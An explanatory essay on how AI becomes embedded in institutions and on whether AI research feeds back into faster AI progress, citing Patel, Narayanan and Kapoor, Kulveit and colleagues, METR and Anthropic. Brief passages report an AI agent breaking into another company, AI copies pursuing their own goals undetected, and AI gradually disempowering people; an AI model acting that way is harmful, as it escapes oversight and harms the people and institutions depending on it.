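Suppose a city gives all 9,000 employees a chatbot that helps them write emails, and gives the 12 clerks in its housing benefit office a system that approves or stops payments. The chatbot has 750 times as many users, but tenants would miss their rent if the payment system vanished overnight, whereas employees without the chatbot would write their own emails.

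Formal authority can be the least important of the four parts. Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, had none, and nobody would have called it intelligent. Because of software faults, it sometimes showed losses at branches that had lost nothing. But the Post Office trusted it, and courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran branches, largely on the basis of such figures.

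An embedded system doesn't need broad abilities either. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that chief executives could hand many of their decisions to many different AI systems, each with fairly narrow skills.

### Patel on intelligence and power

Horizon had power without intelligence. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel thinks that people often confuse the two, and that he once did so himself. When someone asked him what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, describes the objection that followed, which can be set out like this:

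1. Suppose intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains.
2. The most powerful rulers achieve their goals across more domains than anyone else.
3. So the most powerful rulers are the most intelligent people, and Stalin may have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.
4. They aren't, although they are clearly very competent.
5. So the definition is wrong, because what it describes is power.

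Patel thinks that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. Donald Trump is powerful because he has authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine but gained very little power and died in poverty, even though having many people like him made Britain much more powerful. Patel similarly expects automated firms to beat other firms in ordinary competition, rather than one AI to outthink everybody.

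Trevithick's life is ambiguous evidence, though. A defender of the broad definition could say that he was superb at engines but poor at business, so he was never very good at achieving goals across domains. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who reports that IQ correlates only modestly with a person's income but strongly with a country's success. That comparison is weak evidence about causes, because rich countries can afford the schools and health care that raise test scores.

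The definition can still work if it holds resources fixed. Legg and Hutter's version does this by putting every agent in the same environments with the same possible actions, so no agent starts with, say, an army that the others lack. The second premise then fails, because much of what a ruler achieves comes from his office. A fair test would compare what he and a physicist could each do from the same starting position. But Patel's practical point still holds, because a high score on such a test doesn't show how many resources anyone will give the high scorer.

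A weak link between intelligence and power among people also doesn't prove that the link would be weak for machines, because an AI system might one day differ from people in intelligence much more than people differ from one another. Height is a poor guide to skill within a professional basketball team because nearly all the players are tall, but it would be a much better guide if half the team were young children.

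A reader who replied to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum thinks the ability to make copies sets AI apart from human groups. Human groups have to combine people with different talents, such as a physicist who is hopeless at politics and a politician who doesn't know what physics makes possible. Power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the group. An AI could in principle be good at both physics and politics, and thousands of nearly identical copies could pursue the same goals in ways people couldn't prevent or perhaps even detect.

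The reply depends on the assumption that AI systems have their own goals and vastly exceed human ability. Its claim is that they would gain control if "given the opportunity", which in practice means if they had access and authority. A system can steal access, as an agent running on OpenAI models did when it broke into another company in July 2026. Authority is harder to steal because it depends on other people's willingness to act on the system's decisions. Copies of a system could still earn authority, as a reliable supplier earns bigger contracts, and the result would look a lot like Patel's automated firms.

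### If ability stopped rising today

Three wider accounts differ on how AI gets such a position in society and what would happen next. One way to compare them is to imagine that no model ever becomes more capable than today's.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) counts electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. Its main claim is that the route from ability to social effects is long. Narayanan's slides on the same work, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate four stages: researchers develop a method, such as the language model; companies turn it into products, such as code editors; individuals start using them; and organisations, laws and habits adapt. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the two researchers' restatement, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove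 them by improving its own design.

If ability stopped rising, the later stages would continue. Narayanan and Kapoor say no one knows what effects existing abilities alone will have had in three to five years. But they expect change to be slow, citing air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that gradual effects don't make a technology normal, since an abnormal one could also start gradually. This is a fair criticism of the inference, but it would matter less if ability had stopped rising, because better models could no longer cause a sudden jump.

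*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use what other people know. It argues that seeing the models mainly as intelligent agents is a mistake. A price compresses many facts about how a product is made into one number, which a buyer can act on without knowing those facts. A language model compresses an enormous body of text, so someone who asks it for help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

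Every such summary leaves something out, and an institution that relies on the summary may not notice what is missing. Farrell and colleagues give the example of central banks, which reduced the financial economy to a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market before the 2008 crisis.

On this account, most of the important questions would remain open even if AI stopped becoming more able. Print helped bring about the French Revolution without being intelligent, and its effects also depended on institutions that people built around it, such as editors, peer review and libel law. People would still have to settle who owns the models, who profits from them and which rules apply. The paper's claim about agents is less convincing now. Since the paper appeared in March 2025, agents have translated half a million lines of code and managed a shop, though badly. But the comparison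 with institutions can still hold without that claim, since a human official is both an agent and part of a bureaucracy.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that institutions have always needed people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to provide schools and extend political rights. Soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. If AI did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, many governments could be in the same position.

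Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power, and that this could plausibly end in human extinction. Firms and ministries would delegate more and more decisions to AI because rivals that did so were faster or cheaper. Companies that grew rich this way could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of further delegation.

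This account depends more on future ability than the other two, because its central mechanism requires machines that outcompete people in almost every role. Today's systems don't, as OpenAI's figures on its own research tasks suggest. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped now, people would probably keep delegating work that AI already does well. The worst outcomes would be much harder to reach, because states would still depend on workers' taxes and soldiers' obedience.

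The disagreement would be sharpest over jobs that current systems can already do. In medicine, Narayanan and Kapoor point to malpractice liability, professional codes and regulation as reasons why doctors won't simply hand over their decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to be mostly a stopgap. Companies have more reason to get around such a rule when it costs them more.

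### Early cases in medicine and government

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* discusses an American Medical Association survey which found that a majority of American doctors use AI, a figure that includes software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. In those cases the doctor still makes the decision and is liable for it, so the chatbot has little formal authority.

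These numbers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but they predate most of the evidence that AI can beat generalist doctors on difficult written cases. That evidence gives hospitals a stronger reason to rely on AI. The survey also counts doctors rather than decisions, so it doesn't show how often a chatbot changes a diagnosis.

The US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in 2025, tried to use language models and agents for a variety of open-ended tasks, "often very badly", according to *AI as Social Technology* (2026), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi. Shortly after Trump's election in 2024, either Farrell or Shalizi asked someone close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person said it wouldn't, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most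 of those positions anyway.

This is one private conversation, and the essay says the cuts had many causes. But it shows how an institution could come to depend on AI because of abilities AI doesn't have yet. If the experts leave and the promised system disappoints, the institution may have to keep using it because nobody remembers how to do the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar cycle in the economy, where firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

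In the third case, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering wants employees to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Formally, such an agent only gives advice. But if officials learn that proposals with a bad rating don't advance, they will stop submitting them, and the agent will have something close to a veto.

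An agent that rates proposals would also be making political choices. In the Second World War, the American War Production Board had to balance military needs against civilian ones. The essay argues that skill at optimisation can't settle such questions, because there is no objective exchange rate between the two goals. Someone has to choose a rate, and the agent would be choosing one every time it scored a proposal, even if nobody had asked it to.

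Judging an AI system's authority also requires knowing how often staff overrule it, which a count of users doesn't show. Hospitals have measured this for older software that warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. In a 2006 review, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The software had access to prescriptions and appeared on doctors' screens all day, but it had little authority in practice. Many of the alerts were trivial, so ignoring them was often the right decision.

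### One supplier, one mistake

When many institutions use the same model, they can all make the same mistake. Suppose five banks each wrongly turn down 10% of good borrowers. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five turn down the same good borrower is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model with the same data, the chance is 1 in 10. Each bank still has an error rate of 10%, so an inspector who examined the banks one at a time would notice no difference. A borrower who was turned down by the first bank would notice, because she could no longer get a loan by trying the others.

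The people affected are unlikely to be a random tenth of the population. Farrell and colleagues explain that large models tend to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds that the models may give no sign that a case is unfamiliar. Someone with income from three countries could get the same wrong answer everywhere they apply for a loan, whereas at least one of several human loan officers might have dealt with a similar case.

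A shared model is also a single target for manipulation. Chinese provincial officials have long tampered with the statistics their superiors use to judge them. According to the essay, similar tampering is likely if those superiors start relying on reports written by language models, because junior officials can influence the documents the models read. If every ministry used the same model, a trick that worked in one would probably work in the rest.

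Breakdowns can spread in the same way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the damage was disproportionately large because many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Airlines had to cancel thousands of flights.

A second supplier helps with breakdowns, since both are unlikely to fail at the same time. It helps less with wrong answers, because models from different companies often make the same errors. A shared supplier can correct a known mistake everywhere at once, but mistakes are harder to discover when every office gets the same answer.

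### Signs of embedding

Kulveit and colleagues would like to track the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They offer no data on either. An institution that wants to know how far it depends on one system could start with four measurements:

- the share of decisions delegated to the system, both by number and by the money or people affected
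- the override rate, meaning how often staff reject its output
- the time it would take to replace the system, including the time to retrain people
- the effect of an outage of a stated length

Delegated decisions need to be counted both by number and by the money involved, because people may keep the large cases for themselves. If the city's payment system decides 95% of claims but the remaining 5% involve half of the money, the system controls only half of the money, much less than its share of claims.

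The override rate is easy to misread. Let $e$ be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong outputs that staff reject, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that they reject by mistake. The override rate is then

$$e\,c + (1-e)\,f$$

Suppose staff never reject a correct output, so $f = 0$. In one office, the system is wrong 2% of the time and staff catch every error. In another, the system is wrong 20% of the time and staff catch only a tenth of the errors. Both offices have an override rate of 2%, but in the second, 18% of all decisions are wrong and take effect. A manager could tell the offices apart by slipping known errors into the staff's work and seeing how many they catch. Airports test security staff this way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

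Time to replace is harder to measure, because a manager's estimate is usually a guess until someone tries. A rehearsal gives better evidence. For example, the city could ask its clerks to process a day's claims by hand, which would also show how many of them still know how.

Their answer determines how much harm an outage does. Say that the benefit office receives $a = 1{,}000$ claims a day and can process $s = 1{,}100$ with the system, but only $m = 300$ by hand. After an outage of $d$ days, the time needed to clear the backlog is

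$$\frac{d\,(a-m)}{s-a}$$

A three-day outage leaves 2,100 unprocessed claims, which take another 21 days to clear. A two-hour outage would barely be noticeable.

If half of the clerks who know the manual process retire and the city replaces them with people who have only used the system, $m$ falls to 150. Clearing up after the same three-day outage then takes about 25 days. The city has become more dependent on the system, even though the system's ability, the number of claims and the number of clerks have not changed.

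## How deployment feeds back into ability

Opening a model to a billion people doesn't change its test scores, but it may help the developer build a better successor. The revenue may pay for better computing hardware, and the developer can learn from the responses that users found unsatisfactory.

This is a serious objection to treating ability and scale of deployment as unrelated, but they can still be told apart at any one moment, even if they aren't independent over time. No one would measure a child's height by counting meals, but diet does help predict how tall the child will be at 18. Similarly, ChatGPT's user numbers don't measure how able its current model is, but they may help predict how able a later one will be.

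Deployment can raise the ability of later models by bringing in money and data, and by putting copies of a model to work on AI research. The research doesn't require customers, because a developer can deploy the model inside its own company.

### Money for the next model

A useful model brings in revenue, which pays for chips. The developer uses the chips to run experiments and train a better model, which brings in more revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in a set of growth models of AI progress.

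They also estimate what computing power buys. Across existing models, the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. Ten times as much compute therefore goes with

$$6.5 \times \ln 10 \approx 15 \text{ points}$$

which is about a year of progress at the index's recent pace. Some of those points may really come from better methods, since newer models tend to have both.

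Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors fund most of what AI developers spend, so revenue also matters because it helps persuade investors to continue. A bad year for sales could slow the next model even if the current one were excellent. Funding also doesn't always lead to more computing capacity. In the United States, local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. And most research computing doesn't go directly into the finished product. By one estimate the paper cites, OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

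### Practice in the outside world

When a lawyer asks a model to redraft a contract, the model's weights don't change. The conversation can improve a later model only if the developer has permission to use it, finds out whether the redraft was good, and trains on it. Finding out is often the hard part, because if the other side refuses to sign, the lawyer may never mention it.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks that AI can't become superhuman in every field without this kind of experience. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. His argument runs roughly as follows:

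1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
2. For most kinds of work, AI companies have plenty of writing about the work but no record of people doing it.
3. A model that learns more from each example doesn't solve this, because there are no examples.
4. Simulations don't solve it either. AI researchers can't mark attempts at work they don't understand, and nobody knows how customers will react until someone makes them an offer.
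5. So even fully automated AI research wouldn't quickly produce superintelligence in every field. That would take slow and expensive deployment across the economy.

Programming is the main exception to the second premise, since code on the internet is the work itself. Reed says that for most other jobs, training a model is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. On the fourth premise, he points out that software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench's automatic marking.

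The fourth premise is too strong for some fields. DeepMind's AlphaZero could become superhuman at chess by playing against itself because the rules determine who has won. Lean can check a proof without any input from customers. Reed's argument is much more convincing for selling, negotiating or running for office, where success depends on what other people decide to do.

He also considers an AI that could be deployed inexperienced and learn the job almost immediately, but argues that its designers would need a varied set of real problems to tell a good learning method from a bad one. However, they could use unfamiliar games like those in ARC-AGI-3, which test learning and need no customers. It is unknown whether a method that worked on games would also work in a hostile negotiation.

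If Reed is right about even some fields, the total number of users is a poor guide to how much the next model will improve. A billion people asking for recipes give a model less practice in negotiating than a thousand buyers who share their emails and report what they paid.

### Copies that do AI research

Most of the evidence on AI's share of AI research comes from Anthropic, whose business benefits from impressive figures. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80% of the code that the company merged into its software in May 2026. But writing code is only part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of this code has become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

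Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. This comparison measures research ability more directly than a count of merged code does, but choosing well at one point in a project is easier than running the whole project.

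In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. To get this figure, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), the company divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time staff spent on it, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated each one. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check whether the models' ratings were biased in their own favor. Epoch AI has published its own list of more than sixty AI research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5, so readers can at least dispute individual ratings.

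AI can do a large share of the work without making progress much faster. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, also from September, reported no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI. METR examined the question inside Anthropic from August to October, with access to internal data and staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that on well-specified tasks, Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

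These findings are consistent, though they sound contradictory. If the pace of progress rose by 100% and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of double. This estimate is very uncertain, as METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one. At 3 times, with the same 80% share, AI alone would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. The speed-up comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and progress on less clearly specified tasks may be slower.

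Attributing a speed-up to AI also requires ruling out other causes. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This was before developers had capable coding agents and roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. So progress can accelerate substantially without AI doing the research.

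Staff surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but people are bad at estimating their own productivity gains. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) called the results weak evidence, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Even a correct estimate wouldn't show how much faster the company's models improve. Anthropic thinks that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it has observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast. The answer depends largely on how much of their time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

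### Why a loop can slow down

People disagree about whether AI has begun "recursive self-improvement" partly because they mean different things by it. In a research note, METR (2026) lists three uses of the term: any feedback from a model to its successors, feedback strong enough for growth to keep accelerating, and improvement without human help. The first clearly exists. Whether it leads to the second depends on how strong the feedback is, as a simple model can show.

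Let $A$ be the level of AI technology, and keep the number of researchers and chips fixed. Suppose $A$ improves at the rate

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{E}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $E$ is the total strength of the feedback. When $A$ doubles, improvement becomes $2^E$ times as fast. But the next doubling also requires twice as much improvement, so it takes $2^{1-E}$ times as long as the last one. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next four take this long:

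| Feedback | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($E = 0$) | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months | 192 months |
| Below the threshold ($E = 0.8$) | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 |
| Above the threshold ($E = 1.2$) | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 6.9 |

With $E = 0.8$, the feedback cuts the time for five doublings from 31 years to less than seven. Each doubling still takes 15% longer than the last, because improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. With $E = 1.2$, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. In reality, a shortage of something the formula leaves out, such as data, would prevent this.

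The threshold is therefore $E = 1$. Steady progress doesn't show whether AI is above or below it, because developers keep adding researchers and chips, which can keep progress steady even if the feedback loop would slow down without them.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate where AI stands by multiplying three links in the loop. More research effort produces better algorithms, better algorithms produce a more capable model, and a more capable model adds to research effort. They put the first link at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the 6.5 index points from before, on the assumption that better algorithms work like extra compute. The third, $x$, is the proportional gain in research effort from one more index point. For the loop to sustain an acceleration,

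$$1 \times 6.5 \times x > 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x > 0.15$$

Each additional point would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. If productivity at Anthropic really rose fourfold over those 16 points, the gain was about 9% per point, less than the required 15%. The paper concludes that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough".

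That conclusion depends on averaging over the whole period. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the gain would have been 19% per point, above the threshold. If only a twofold gain had come in those eight points, it would again have been 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point has been increasing. In its note, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

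Tadepalli asks where the existing trends would lead if they continued. His model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a given stock of chips can do on those tasks. Efficiency adds copies, in effect. If only efficiency improves, the growing crowd of copies ends up waiting for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks. An acceleration requires the return on research to be above 1 for both:

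- **Capability:** 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22
- **Efficiency:** 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52

The efficiency figure is close to 1 because AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient each year while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an acceleration, because the input data are poor and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments need.

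The two papers are compatible. AI still supplies a small part of research effort, so its feedback can be weak now and strengthen as it takes over more tasks. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI is on track to automate most of this work within a few years. But automation alone wouldn't guarantee acceleration. Both papers estimate the basic return on research to be near 1, so modest errors in the data could change the conclusion about whether progress would accelerate.

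An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent to a robot that picks the apples within its reach, so progress is fast until those are gone. Some improvements have a fixed ceiling. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its use. And AI might improve rapidly at tasks with checkable results, including much of AI research, but slowly at the work that Reed thinks requires customers.

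### A better model or more copies

If a company's research speeds up after it introduces a new model, the cause may be a more capable model or simply more use of AI. A chart from OpenAI shows that its median researcher spent almost nothing on agents in February 2026 and about $600 a day by late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the quality of the model and the amount of use rose together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

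Cunningham and colleagues combine the two in one formula. If $K$ is the computing power for running AI researchers and $C$ is the model's capability, the effective number of AI researchers is

$$N = K\,C^{\gamma}$$

They take $\gamma$ to be roughly 0.15 to 0.3, with $C$ defined as $e$ raised to the index score. One more index point is then worth 16% to 35% more copies. The 16-point improvement would be worth roughly 11 to 120 times as many copies, a range too wide to be very useful.

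The formula also implies that enough copies of a weak model can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, by the same logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Running more copies of a model may only produce more failed attempts if the task is beyond its ability.

An experiment could separate the two effects by changing one at a time. Researchers would give the old and new models the same unpublished research problems, the same harness and the same amount of human help, and run each with few copies and with many. Here are invented results, in problems solved per week:

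| | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 | 26 |
| New model | 32 | 50 |

The company's total output rises 2.5-fold, from 20 to 50. Running ten times as many copies of the old model would raise output by a factor of 1.3, and switching to the better model while keeping 100 copies would raise it by a factor of 1.6. Multiplied together, these give 2.08. The remaining factor of 1.2 comes from making both changes at once, perhaps because the new model makes better use of other copies. Each copy of the new model may also need more chips, so the researchers should repeat the comparison with equal computing power.

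METR has tried something similar on one problem, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. As The Decoder reports, six models worked on it separately, each with a budget of up to $10,000, starting from code that people had already improved many times. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each further 1% of speed. The models made only small contributions. Comparing different models at the same budget, and the same model at different budgets, separates the effect of quality from that of quantity. However, one heavily optimised program can't represent AI research in general.

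Developers could get better evidence from their own staff. No public figures exist for how much they spend on running models for research, and Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish them. They also suggest a randomised trial to measure how much extra capability raises productivity. A company could give a randomly chosen half of its research teams a new model for a month while the rest keep the old one. Both halves would need the same spending limit, because otherwise the teams with the new model would probably run more copies too, as OpenAI's researchers seem to have done in August.
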